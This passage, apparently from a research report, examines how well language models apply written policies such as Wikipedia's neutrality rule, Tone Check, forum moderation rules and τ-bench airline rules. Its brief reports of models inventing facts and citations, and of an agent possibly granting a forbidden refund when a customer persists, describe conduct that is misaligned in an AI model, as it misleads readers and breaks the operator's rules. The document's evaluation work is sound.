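Small classifiers trained on editors' decisions are better suited to judging tone, but Johnson and colleagues warn against using them on text from outside Wikipedia. These classifiers have learned Wikipedia's style, so they could fail a model's neutral rewrite for sounding different, or pass a slanted one that sounds like Wikipedia.

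A model judge is still useful if researchers measure its mistakes and correct for them. Suppose a panel checks a random sample and finds that the judge passes 90% of compliant rewrites and 30% of non-compliant ones. If the judge passes 78% of all the rewrites, the share that actually complies is (0.78 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30), or 80%. Hwang and TeBlunthuis plan a similar correction for their dataset.

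The correction works only if the judge's error rates hold for the text it is judging. For example, a judge may miss more violations in rewrites by a closely related model, because the two models tend to overlook the same problems. Researchers should therefore have the panel check a separate sample for each model they test. This still requires expert editors, but far fewer hours of their time.

### Using the survival of edits

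Another cheap method is to check whether Wikipedia's editors keep a change or undo it. This uses the community's real decisions, and the data are free to collect.

Wikibench provides evidence against relying on records of which edits people undid. Kuo and colleagues compared two programs that Wikipedia uses to find damaging edits. ORES, the older one, learned from labels that editors had given for this purpose. Revert-Risk, which the Wikimedia Foundation built to replace it, learned from which edits people had undone. The Foundation had reported that Revert-Risk was better in almost every scenario at predicting which edits people would undo. On Wikibench's labels, however, ORES did better, scoring 0.84 to Revert-Risk's 0.79, where the score is the chance of ranking a damaging edit above a harmless one.

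For example, one editor was removing vandalism, and the vandal kept undoing the removal. Revert-Risk correctly flagged the editor's edit as likely to be undone, but the edit was an improvement. ORES and the participants both judged it harmless.

Neutrality edits would probably have the same problem. Editors may undo a good correction because it comes from someone banned from the subject, and a bad edit may survive because nobody has read it. Johnson and colleagues point out that an edit that lasts a few seconds matters much less than one that many readers see, so researchers would at least need to count views as well as the days an edit survives.

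Survival can also favor positive facts over negative ones. In a 2015 experiment, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow added positive and negative facts from reliable sources to the biographies of US senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and more quickly. A model trained or tested on survival could learn to leave out well-sourced criticism of politicians in office, which would violate due weight.

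Collecting survival data for a new model also means putting its untested edits into articles that people are reading, and volunteers would have to find and repair the bad ones. Kuo and colleagues remind researchers that Wikipedia is not a laboratory. They kept their own experimental pages in a sandbox, an area of the site for testing, and a first test of a model's neutrality could be run there too.

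## What has happened when models were used on Wikipedia?

Wikipedia uses a small model to warn newcomers about the tone of their writing. Early results suggest that the warnings caused little disruption and may have helped slightly. But since March 2026, the English edition has banned the use of large models to write or rewrite its articles, with two narrow exceptions. The ban followed months of complaints about machine-written text, many of them about bad sourcing and the work of cleaning up, not neutrality.

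### How Tone Check works

The Wikimedia Foundation built Tone Check because many newcomers don't realize that promotional writing breaks the rules. According to Wikipedia's page *Edit check/Tone Check*, an October 2024 analysis of English Wikipedia found that when newer volunteers added content, 56% of their edits contained "peacock" words. Editors undid 22% of these edits, compared with about 15% of those without such words. The Foundation hopes people will correct their own wording before they publish, leaving experienced editors more time for subtler problems.

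Tone Check uses BERT, a small language model that Google introduced in 2018. The Foundation fine-tuned it to recognize promotional, derogatory or otherwise subjective language. It classifies text but doesn't suggest new wording.

When someone adds a passage in Wikipedia's visual editor, the software sends the model the new text, the article's title and the language. Wikimedia's source code also has a field for the original text, but the software leaves it empty, so the model can't compare the passage with the one it replaces. The model also doesn't receive the article's sources. It can learn to flag words such as "excellent", but it can't check whether a view deserves the space it gets.

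The model estimates how likely it is that each passage has a problem with tone. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the person sees a card, while still writing, with a request to reconsider the tone. They can revise the passage, or decline and give a reason, such as that the warning is irrelevant. After volunteers helped look for ways the tool could go wrong, the Foundation changed the card to make it clearer that the warning is uncertain, according to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator.

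The default threshold is 0.8, and Wikimedia's *mw.editcheck.ToneCheck* gives the permitted range as 0.5 to 1. Each language edition can choose its own threshold. The Foundation's plans on Wikimedia Phabricator also included letting volunteers turn the tool off for particular pages, or for types of page such as biographies and active conflicts. Volunteers could list words the tool should never flag, and a silent mode would tag suspect edits.

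A list of permitted words would prevent some predictable mistakes, such as flagging the name "Boston Massacre". But if editors exempted "massacre" everywhere, the tool would also stop flagging the word where a writer had used it to take sides.

The Foundation has also experimented with a larger model that follows written instructions. Developers gave it a prompt based on Wikipedia's Manual of Style and had it name the rules that a paragraph broke. Their example on Wikimedia Phabricator uses the text "Some people say that Wikipedia is the best encyclopedia ever." The desired response names the neutrality policy and the guidance on peacock and weasel words, and explains what is wrong with "best" and "some people say". A newcomer could learn more from this than from a general warning about tone. But the developers considered it a proof of concept and thought it would need a lot more work before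 editors could use it in real time.

### The volunteers' review

Staff at the Foundation reviewed the first version of the model and found nothing they thought warranted a change. They then asked experienced volunteers to judge recent edits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Invite volunteers to review Peacock language model (v1)*, the Foundation wanted at least three reviewers per language, and ideally five or more, with edits from the previous 12 months. Reviewers could see how each edit had changed the text and answered yes or no. The first round covered English, Spanish, French, Portuguese and Japanese.

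This was a better test than using one old edit as the answer key, because several people judged recent text. But as one volunteer pointed out, a yes-or-no answer doesn't identify the words at fault. A model could flag the right passage because of a harmless word and still be marked correct.

Tone Check's developers report in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Document Tone Check model confidence threshold configurability on mediawiki.org* that testing suggests the tool agrees with volunteers 95% of the time at the default threshold of 0.8. They add that the threshold only sets how confident the model must be before the tool shows a warning, not the share of violations the tool catches.

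The 95% most likely refers to precision, since the Foundation had set precision targets for the model. That would mean volunteers agreed with about 19 of every 20 warnings. A tool with that precision could still miss most violations. Suppose 100 edits have a tone that breaks the policy, and the tool gives 20 warnings, 19 of them correct. Its precision is 95%, but its recall is 19% because it missed 81 of the 100 violations.

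The figure could instead mean that the tool and the volunteers agreed on 95% of all the edits, including those without a warning. It would then be even weaker evidence about missed violations, because a tool that never gave a warning could also reach 95% if violations were rare.

Tone Check seems to miss a good deal of non-neutral wording. It appeared in only 9% of the published edits that added content in the early experiment, while more than half of newcomers' edits in the English analysis contained peacock words. This gap suggests that the tool flags edits conservatively, but it doesn't measure recall, because the two figures come from different languages and a peacock word can be harmless, for instance inside a quotation. The Foundation considered lowering the threshold to reach more edits, but decided not to change the tool during the experiment.

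Caution makes sense for a tool aimed at newcomers, because a false warning could discourage someone whose writing was fine. But an editor should not take a lack of warning as evidence that a passage is neutral.

### The experiment on three Wikipedias

The Foundation began a controlled experiment on the French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedias on September 3, 2025. Half of the people editing articles on each site could receive warnings, and the other half were the control group. Both groups included people without accounts, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Deploy config change to start the Tone Check A/B Test*.

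The Foundation hypothesized that warnings would reduce the share of newcomers' edits that other editors undid for breaking the neutrality policy or related rules. It mainly measured the share of new content published without biased language and the share that editors did not undo. It also tracked whether people who started an edit published it, in case the warnings discouraged them.

Neither main measure tests the hypothesis perfectly. One is whether editors undo a change, which they do for many reasons besides neutrality. The other relies on software to detect biased language, so a writer could improve the result by deleting an obviously biased adjective while leaving the account slanted.

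The Foundation decided in advance what it would do after each likely outcome. The table summarizes the plan from Wikimedia Phabricator's *[MILESTONE] Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check*.

| Outcome with Tone Check | Planned response |
|---|---|
| The share of edits that people complete falls by 20% or more | Pause and consider limiting the warnings or changing the design |
| Editors undo more of the edits, or block more of the people who made them | Pause and look for patterns of abuse |
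| More edits avoid biased language and survive for 48 hours | Expand the tool |
| More edits avoid biased language, but editors undo more of them | Pause and investigate the detection tools |
| Biased language does not decrease, and there is no disruption | Pause and find out why |

Wikimedia Phabricator's *[A/B Test] Report on Tone Check leading indicators* gives results for September 8 to 22, 2025. In the test group, 125 of 1,377 published edits that added content triggered a warning. People completed 66.7% of the edits that triggered one, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group. This drop was much smaller than the 20% that would have led the Foundation to pause. Editors blocked fewer than 1% of the people who published after a warning.

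Editors also undid slightly fewer edits when the writer had seen a warning. Compared with similar edits in the control group, the rate was 5.3% lower on desktop computers and 19% lower on mobile devices. These relative reductions are based on very small numbers. Even if editors had undone a fifth of all 125 edits, or 25, a 5.3% reduction would be only about one edit. The Foundation said it needed more data to confirm many of the findings.

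When people changed their text in response to a warning, editors undid their edits about half as often as similar edits in the control group. This comparison is less fair because people who take advice may also be more careful in other ways, so their edits might have survived more often even without the tool.

Writers dismissed at least one warning in 57% of the published edits that had one (64% on desktop and 39% on mobile). The dismissed warnings may still have been correct, because the tool is meant for people who may not know the policy. For the same reason, the Foundation will get only a rough estimate of false alarms from its plan to measure how often people call a warning irrelevant. An experienced editor would have to read the dismissed warnings to determine which were correct.

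After a final report on the experiment, the Foundation planned to turn Tone Check on by default for newcomers and other less experienced contributors on the three sites in the week of March 23, 2026, according to an announcement plan on Wikimedia Phabricator. Its original plan had listed five possible outcomes of the experiment, only one of which led to expansion, so the decision suggests that more edits avoided biased language and were kept. The decision doesn't show how large the improvement was, and the September figures are too early to show this.

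By July 2026 the rollout to the three sites was complete, but Wikimedia Phabricator's *Create way for volunteers to review and offer feedback about Tone Check* still listed the expansion to all Wikipedias as open. The model supports 17 languages, and the Foundation wants about 1,000 labelled examples before adding another. Wikimedia Phabricator's *AI/ML Request* explains that the model must both handle the language and fit each community's rules on biased language. Communities with detailed policies and well-organized examples will therefore get the tool more easily.

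The same model supports Revise Tone, which shows newcomers passages in existing articles that may need a more neutral tone. The Foundation tested it on the Arabic, English, French and Portuguese Wikipedias. Newcomers' completion rate was 38.7% higher than for the usual copyediting task, and the quality of their edits did not drop, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Revise Tone Structured Task*. The test ended on July 9, 2026, and the feature is now available to everyone on those four sites. The result shows newcomers are willing to do this work, but a completed task could still leave the passage biased.

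### English Wikipedia restricts model-written text

Tone Check leaves the writing to people. Editors on English Wikipedia have been much less willing to accept text that a model wrote. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that their earlier guideline prohibited only using a model to generate a new article from scratch, and that many editors regarded that guideline as a placeholder.

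Editors needed several attempts to agree on a replacement. According to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026), the administrator Chaotic Enby said that editors wanted change but could not agree on how to carry it out, and found earlier proposals too vague or too rigid. Meanwhile, administrators were receiving more and more reports about problems with language models, and editors felt overwhelmed.

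On March 20, 2026, editors accepted a guideline that prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The news site Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2. The guideline applies to existing articles as well as new ones and allows two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing. They must review the suggestions, and the model may not add content of its own.
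- Editors may use a model to help translate an article into English if they know the original language well enough to check the translation.

The guideline's stated reason for the ban is that model-written text often violates several core content policies. These cover sourcing and original research as well as neutrality, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age.

The rule prohibits the kind of rewriting tested in the experiments described earlier. An editor may not have a model neutralize a paragraph that someone else wrote, even if the result complies with the neutrality policy. The editor can still use a model's suggestions to correct the grammar of their own draft, as long as the suggestions add no content.

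The guideline also warns against acting on style alone, because some people naturally write like a model. Other editions make their own rules. German-language Wikipedia had already adopted a broader ban, supported by almost two-thirds of participants, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

### Complaints about neutrality

For *LLMs in Wikipedia*, Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025) interviewed 16 people who had used language models to edit Wikipedia. The interviewees had made anywhere from about ten edits to more than 159,000. Most had used ChatGPT, and some had also tried Claude, Grok or other models, but the study doesn't identify the versions. The interviews can show what kinds of problems editors notice, but there are too few to show how common each problem is.

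Editors' main complaint about neutrality was that the models were too positive. One experienced editor objected to phrases such as "it's one of the best", which need a reliable source. He found such language especially common when a model wrote from scratch. Another editor said his revisions neutralized the tone of model-written text.

Volunteer editors started WikiProject AI Cleanup in December 2023 after noticing similar habits in several odd articles. The group finds and removes machine-written text that breaks Wikipedia's rules. The articles shared phrases such as "stands as a testament" and "rich cultural heritage", and some ended with a conclusion or had a section explaining why the subject mattered. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Comment les éditeurs de Wikipédia font en sorte que l'encyclopédie reste rédigée* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an interview with Ellia Lebleu,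 one of the project's founders.

By 2025, the volunteers were looking more at the structure of the writing, such as repeated lists of three and sentences that deny one thing to assert another. No single sign is proof, but several together may justify a closer look. They also consider behavior. Someone who publishes five articles within five minutes, each several thousand words long, probably did not write them by hand.

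Signs of machine writing are different from violations of the neutrality policy. The phrase "rich cultural heritage" is praise, so it may break the policy whoever wrote it, but a list of three facts doesn't. As models lose their most obvious verbal habits, volunteers may find machine-written text harder to identify, but that wouldn't show whether the text gives each view its due weight.

The examples in these accounts are mostly about tone, perhaps because tone is much easier to check than weight. The lack of complaints about weight is therefore poor evidence that models judge it well.

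### Complaints about sources and workload

Editors also complained about problems that a perfectly neutral tone would not fix. They told Zhou and colleagues that models invented facts and references. One said that the search tool Perplexity sometimes gave no sources and at other times cited "unreliable junk commercial websites". These problems violate Wikipedia's policies on verifiability and original research.

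Wiki Education, an organization that supports students who edit Wikipedia, examined articles that a detection program called Pangram had flagged as machine-written. More than two-thirds of them cited real, relevant-looking sources that did not contain the information, according to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence contained information that was not in its source.

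An editor can detect that a book is invented by searching for its title, but has to read a real book to discover that it doesn't support a claim. An impartial tone may even make a false claim harder to notice, because nothing in the wording looks suspicious. When citations don't reflect what the sources say, editors also can't judge due weight from the article alone.

Model-written text mainly burdens the people who check it. Wiki Education's staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them. One editor in the interview study said he had to check every word a model wrote. For a volunteer community, this burden can be reason enough to restrict model-written text, even if some of it is good.

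Some editors object to AI-generated text because of its origin as well as its quality. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (October 2026) described the ban as an effort to protect a "purely human-written corpus". One editor told Zhou and colleagues that he had seen people severely criticize an article for being AI-generated, and thought that editors sometimes attacked good work for this reason. The ban therefore doesn't measure how often models break the neutrality policy, because it can also exclude articles that comply with the policy.

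### Wales's position and the case for assistance

Jimmy Wales also opposes letting models edit articles directly because he thinks AI is not yet trustworthy enough. He told the news agency AFP on June 22, 2026 that newer models invent things less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He thought AI agents could still help by alerting editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

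His objection is about accuracy, so improving a model's judgment of tone wouldn't resolve it. It doesn't rule out having a model find a problem or a possible source while a person decides what to do, which is very different from Grokipedia's approach.

The interview study provides some support for this approach. Experienced editors used models to find sources, convert tables, write code for graphs and suggest better phrasing. One learned from ChatGPT that two vegetables had been crossed to create a new one, checked the claim, and added it to the article. Another received unusual praise for copyediting a section, then revealed that ChatGPT had done it. Several thought models had improved their work, but Zhou and colleagues didn't compare the quality of their edits with and without a model.

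These editors evaluated a model's suggestions, checked facts against sources, and rewrote the text to suit Wikipedia. Some also asked several chatbots the same question to see whether the answers agreed. Agreement is a weak check, because the chatbots may have learned the same mistake. Reading the source is a better check, but the time it takes reduces the benefit of using a model, and over-editing adds to that time.

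Review also depends on the reviewer's knowledge. An editor with 20 years' experience told Zhou and colleagues that he quickly knew which suggestions Wikipedia would allow, whereas a new user would "just accept, accept, accept". A newcomer said he had read a model's text several times but couldn't decide what to remove. He understood the problem only after another editor pointed it out.

Newcomers therefore have the most to gain from help with the policy and are the least able to tell when that help is wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend tools that teach people the community's norms as they work. Tone Check does this in a small way by prompting newcomers to review their text before publishing and leaving the wording to them. But they can also ignore the warning. If a wiki tagged edits published after a dismissed warning, experienced editors could check them, though this would add to the workload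 that Tone Check is meant to reduce.

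## What does this show about models following written policies in general?

Researchers have found with many policies besides Wikipedia's that a model can know a written policy well and still misapply it. Models have done best where a policy's terms are definite and they are given the evidence, and worst where a decision depends on context, outside sources or a community's earlier decisions. Neutrality is among the harder policies to apply, especially its requirement of due weight. The neutrality results are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can follow an airline's refund rules, but a better guide to whether it can follow the vaguer parts of an AI company's instructions for its own models.

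### Knowing a rule and applying it

Ashkinaze and colleagues frame their study with a distinction from Lucy Suchman's 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*. Suchman argued that AI systems execute plans, which are procedures derived in advance from general principles, while humans perform situated actions, which are responses to particular circumstances. In these terms, the neutrality policy is a plan, and editors perform a situated action when they decide whether an article may state a particular claim in Wikipedia's voice.

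The distinction fits language models only loosely. Programmers wrote the procedures that the AI systems of 1987 followed, but a language model learns from a huge number of particular texts, and nobody gives it a procedure for recognizing bias. When GPT-4 objected to the word "hypocrite" in a sentence that attributed it to an advertisement, it seems to have reacted to a loaded word rather than applied the policy too rigidly. A strict reading of the rule on attribution would have led to the right answer.

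Kolla, Salunkhe and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Mod*, found a clear example of a model that could explain a rule but failed to apply it. They tested GPT-3.5 on Reddit, where volunteer moderators enforce each forum's own rules. In the forum r/changemyview, people post opinions they hold and invite others to change them, and the rules ban neutral stances. GPT-3.5 could define a neutral stance and give made-up examples of one. Yet it approved a post titled "Running is the best form of exercise", whose author attributed that view to a friend and had seen better results from weight-lifting. The model wrote that the post "adequately explains the reasoning behind the user's view".

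When the researchers told GPT-3.5 that a post broke a particular rule, it could consistently point to the offending part, but without being told, it had trouble recognizing that the rule applied. Similarly, GPT-4 removed most of the offending words when told a sentence was biased, but struggled to distinguish biased sentences from neutral ones.

### Early tests on forum rules

Kolla and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the rules of several forums and asked it whether each of 744 posts broke them. It approved 554 of the 600 permitted posts (92%) but caught only 62 of the 144 violations (43%). Its overall accuracy was 83%, barely better than the 81% it would have scored by approving every post.

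The two percentages are not directly comparable, because only two forums supplied both permitted posts and violations. The violations were also unusual, because the researchers wanted ones that a keyword filter would miss, and they wrote or generated three-quarters of them. Even so, GPT-3.5 did best when a keyword revealed the violation. For example, it could enforce a ban on hypothetical history questions when a post contained "what if".

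In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) ran a much larger test using real moderators' decisions. For each of 95 Reddit forums, they gave GPT-3.5 the rules and 1,000 comments, half of which moderators had removed. In the median forum, the model's accuracy was 64%, its precision 83% and its recall 40%, so it was usually right when it flagged a comment but missed most of the removals.

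The model's accuracy was 82% on r/movies but only 42% on r/AskHistorians and 38% on r/askscience, two forums where moderators often need expert knowledge. On r/askscience, its published recall was 11%, meaning it missed nearly nine in ten of the comments that moderators had removed. Combined with the published precision of 87%, that recall would give an accuracy of about 55% on an evenly divided set, not 38%, so either the set was uneven or one of the figures is wrong.

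*Toxicity Detection is NOT all you Need* (Cao, Domingo and colleagues, 2023) examined r/AskHistorians one rule at a time. A volunteer moderator of the forum collected 11 to 13 violations of nearly every one of its 23 rules, leaving out borderline cases. GPT-4 and Llama 2 had a precision or recall below 70% on half the rules. Each label recorded only a post's main violation, so a model could be marked wrong for correctly identifying another one.

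Cao and colleagues then asked 11 of the forum's moderators how good a tool would have to be for them to use it. Neither model was good enough for 6 of the 23 rules, including those on sources, digressions and the forum's scope. The moderators wanted high recall for complex rules such as the one on plagiarism, and high precision for simple ones such as the ban on jokes. A moderator can recognize a joke without help, so a tool that flags harmless comments as jokes mostly wastes time.

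These models are all old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The differences between rules are more informative, because even a current model can't judge a historian's sources without knowing the subject.

### Four explanations for the gap

Models and communities might disagree because models lack context, because models apply a general notion of neutrality instead of the community's, because communities rely on precedents that aren't in the policy, or because the labels are wrong. More than one of these explanations can be true. The table shows what each predicts and an experiment that would help distinguish it from the others.

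| Explanation | Prediction | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Editors who see only the sentence also do badly | Give a model and a group of editors the sentence, then the article, then its sources, and score both at each step |
| A general notion of neutrality | Errors lean one way, and changing the policy text barely affects them | Reverse one rule in the prompt and see whether the verdicts reverse |
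| Unwritten precedent | Capable outsiders with the same policy text make the same errors as the model | Add relevant past decisions with the reasons for them, and compare the effect with that of unrelated decisions |
| Noise in the labels | Errors cluster where editors disagree, and new judges often side with the model | Have a new panel judge the cases without seeing the old labels or the model's verdicts |

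Reversing a rule is an especially useful test. Suppose the prompt contains an invented policy that requires writers to attribute every scientific fact. "The sky is blue" would violate it, and "Physicists believe the sky is blue" would comply. The policy has no precedents, its text determines the right answers, and judging the sentences requires no outside evidence. If a model kept applying Wikipedia's rule, none of the other three explanations could account for it.

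Missing context may explain some of the errors. Kumar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rejudge 4,131 comments it had got wrong, this time showing it the comment each one was replying to. This corrected 35% of the errors, including 40% of the false alarms but only 6% of the missed violations. The test probably exaggerates the benefit, because it included only comments GPT-3.5 had misjudged. Some of those verdicts might have changed with any new prompt, and the extra context could have made some right verdicts wrong. Missing context also can't explain GPT-4's mistake about the advertisement.

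Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models may "over-learn" a general notion of neutrality from the web, so that adapting it to one community requires changing the models' parameters. Two findings fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 and Mistral Medium erred in opposite directions when given the same prompts. And when Kumar and colleagues gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 the same rules and comments, median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while precision rose from 75% to 83%. The verdicts therefore depended heavily on the model as well as the rules.

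Vague rules probably make this worse. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024) notes that when a community's only rule is "be good", models may fall back on generally accepted good behavior, even if the community deliberately has few rules to encourage free speech. But detailed policies do change models' verdicts. The full Bluesky policy roughly halved the number of posts that newer models flagged, so prompts can at least partly override a model's general notions.

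The system that Lu and colleagues built for Xiaohongshu, which looked up similar past cases, did far better than a model with only the written policy. This is good evidence that past decisions can contain information that a policy omits. Ten labelled examples did not help the older models detect bias, but a sentence marked "biased" is a poor substitute for a precedent because it doesn't include the editor's reason.

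Similar cases can also mislead a model. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models the past Bluesky decisions most similar to each new post, the models flagged too many posts and did worse than when given typical examples of each violation. This is likely because the researchers chose only posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations for their similarity, not the permitted examples. A fair test of precedent needs similar examples of both violations and permitted posts.

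*SLM-Mod* (2024) reports that small fine-tuned models can outperform large general-purpose ones at content moderation. This fits the precedent explanation and the previous one equally well, because fine-tuning teaches a model past decisions and also changes its general notions. It could also teach the model to repeat moderators' mistakes.

Some of a model's apparent errors come from noise in the labels used to score it. Kumar and colleagues had two raters review 244 of GPT-3.5's apparent errors on the forum r/worldnews. The raters agreed with the model on 48% of its supposed false alarms and 16% of the removals it had supposedly missed. One supposed false alarm was a plain insult, which the forum's rules forbid. Moderators may never have seen such comments.

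The raters knew which comments counted as errors and were apparently part of the research team, so moderators might have sided with the model less often than the raters did. Noise is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Cao and colleagues used only clear violations that one of the forum's moderators had chosen, and the models still did badly on many rules.

Noisy labels and a general notion of bias probably explain much of the gap for neutral wording. Missing context and precedent likely matter more for due weight. Nobody seems to have run all four experiments on the same neutrality cases.

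### Classifiers that read the policy

Developers now build classifiers that receive a policy along with each text they judge. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one whose verdict depends only on the rules currently in force. It may label something harmful as safe if no rule covers it, and it must enforce a new rule as soon as someone adds one.

Some of these classifiers also reason before they answer. The prompt in *GSPR* (2025) lists the policies and requires step-by-step reasoning, a verdict and the most relevant category. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a model that can answer immediately or first write a short explanation of how the operator's policy applies. The quick answers work well as a first filter, and a person can review the explanations.

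OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) shows what training a model to reason from a policy can add. OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it classified the text correctly under every policy.

| Model size | Correct under every policy: gpt-oss | Correct under every policy: gpt-oss-safeguard |
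|---|---|---|
| Larger (120b) | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Smaller (20b) | 32.1% | 43.6% |

The two safeguard models are further-trained versions of the two gpt-oss models, and the training raised their scores by 12 to 14 percentage points. GPT-5 thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, a model OpenAI uses internally, scored highest at 52.2%. The scores are low partly because the scoring is strict. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right about 47% of the time.

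The test used OpenAI's internal policies, so the models may have learned something about those policies in particular during training. The improvement was much smaller on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, where the larger model's F1 rose from 80.4% to 82.9%. OpenAI also warns that the models' written reasoning may contain language that does not reflect the policy they received, so a reviewer should check any rule the models quote against the policy itself.

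Such training doesn't always help. Majumdar and colleagues tested Shieldstral, a safety model that its developers fine-tuned to accept different policies. Given Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of random posts, although fewer than 3% broke the rules. Its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general-purpose model it was built from. It was trained to judge conversations with AI systems, which may be one reason it did badly on social media posts.

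The best model on random posts, Gemini 3.5, had 55% precision and 67% recall with the full policy. Bluesky's own moderation system made no false alarms on these posts but caught only 12% of the violations. However, the researchers labelled the posts themselves, and their labels may differ from those Bluesky's moderators would have chosen. Bluesky also doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had to substitute the rules of the software that applies some of Bluesky's labels.

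Two capable models can apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually gave a post the same label, but when they disagreed, they also tended to cite different rules. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and often couldn't agree on which model was right. Their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance, compared with 0.81 when the researchers labelled the posts as safe or unsafe. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the two reviewers chose the same verdict as better only 40% of the time. Some of the disagreement between models therefore comes from the policy's ambiguity.

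A test with another Wikipedia policy went much better than the neutrality experiments. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model argues that a text breaks a policy, another defends the text, and a third decides, all using relevant passages of the policy. The researchers replaced the system's usual safety policies with one on Wikipedia vandalism and tested it on 100 edits, half of them vandalism. It classified 90% correctly, with a margin of error of about six points.

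This suggests that some of Wikipedia's policies are not hard for models to apply, though the systems and test sets differed too much for a direct comparison with the 58% in the neutrality experiment. A general idea of vandalism is also enough to recognize many cases with little need to read the policy, such as when an edit replaces a paragraph with an insult.

### Company rules with checkable answers

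Other tests use an agent, which is a model that can take actions through software. The agent is given a company's rules and has to serve a simulated customer. In τ-bench (2024), it works for an airline or an online shop. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes τ-bench's 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, each written to have one correct outcome under the policy. If a customer wants a refund on a nonrefundable ticket, for example, the agent has to refuse. A program then compares the company's database with what it should contain.

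The policy is designed to settle every case. As *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) explains, any departure from it is an error, so "correctness is well defined". The benchmark also repeats tasks to measure how consistently an agent follows the rules. An agent with a 90% chance of handling a request correctly on each attempt would succeed four times in a row only 66% of the time, if its errors were independent.

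Even definite answers can be hard to test properly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. Refusing a forbidden refund and ignoring the customer both leave the database unchanged. A good score could come partly from inaction, much as GPT-3.5 would have scored 81% in the forum test by approving everything.

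Later benchmarks check more than the database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) reports that τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks, also checks written statements about what should have happened. *CXBench* (2026) scores an agent's procedure separately from the outcome, because an agent might process a return correctly but fail to ask the customer for the required confirmation. It uses fixed checks for the order of the steps and the agent's authority to take them, while a model judges requirements that depend on meaning.

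Parts of Wikipedia's neutrality policy would allow similar checks. A program can check whether a rewrite still contains "unfortunately", and a person can check whether a named critic expressed the opinion in the cited source. But no database lists how much space an article should give a minority view.

Sometimes a policy doesn't determine an answer. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* studies conflicts between a user's stored preferences and a written procedure when neither has priority. It can't measure accuracy in these cases, so it measures which one a model favors. Similarly, before editors reached a decision in the dispute over the "Gaza genocide" article, a test could have shown which of the two competing principles a model preferred, but not whether the model was right.

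### How far the neutrality results generalize

The table compares policies on three features that affect how hard they are to apply. It is only a rough guide, because nobody has measured agreement the same way for every policy.

| Policy | How definite the terms are | Outside evidence needed | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline rules in τ-bench | Very | The customer's booking | One right outcome by design |
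| Wikipedia's vandalism policy | Fairly | Usually little | Probably high in obvious cases |
| Wikipedia's verifiability policy | Fairly | The cited source | High among trained coders |
| Bluesky's moderation policy | Mixed: "nudity" is clearer than "rude" | Sometimes the rest of the conversation | High overall, but low on posts that divided the models |
| Neutrality: wording | Partly | Sometimes the sources | Fairly high among trained coders |
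| Neutrality: due weight | Hardly | The literature on the subject | Not measured |

The neutrality results should generalize best to policies that are similar in all three respects, such as a newspaper's fairness guidelines or a forum's rule against misleading answers. They are much less relevant to refund rules. Some rules within a policy can also be much harder to apply than others, so one overall score may not show which rules a model can't apply.

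A community can make some terms more precise by writing down exceptions and decided cases. Bluesky's policy has about 3,000 words and Meta's about 26,000, most of them details about enforcement. Such details helped models on Bluesky, but more detail can't supply missing evidence. Even a much longer neutrality policy would not include what archaeologists think about a particular ruined city.

Wikipedia is an unusually favorable case in one respect, because models have trained on so much of it. A model might do worse with an equally vague policy from a small organization whose past decisions it has never seen.

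### What this means for a company's own specification

The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic write for their models contain both definite rules and broad ones. A ban on a specific act is definite, much like an airline's refund rule. Anthropic's phrase "genuinely contested" is broad and raises the same difficulties as "seriously contested" in Wikipedia's policy.

If current models failed a fair test of neutrality, companies would have reason to worry about the broad rules. They could not assume that a model applies a rule as its writers intended just because it explains the rule correctly, so they would have to test the model on many cases. They would also have to repeat the tests for each new model, because the two versions of GPT-3.5 enforced the same forum rules very differently.

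Written specifications could still work despite such a failure. A company can train a model on its specification and on examples of how to apply it, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues only put a short version of the policy in a prompt. The company also has the authority to decide what its document means, and it can rewrite an ambiguous rule without first getting thousands of volunteers to agree.

Success would be encouraging because it would show that a model can learn how people apply broad terms to new cases. But it would not show that the model will follow a policy when it has a reason not to. In the neutrality experiments, nobody pressured the model to break the rules. τ-bench comes closer to testing this because customers ask for things the rules forbid. An agent may understand that a ticket is nonrefundable and still refund it if the customer persists.

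Outsiders could also verify success on Wikipedia's policy more easily than success on a company's specification, because anyone can recruit experienced editors and compare a model's verdicts with theirs. Only the company can say with authority how it meant its broad rules to apply, so outsiders would need the company to publish many decided cases, with reasons, including some it had not used in training.
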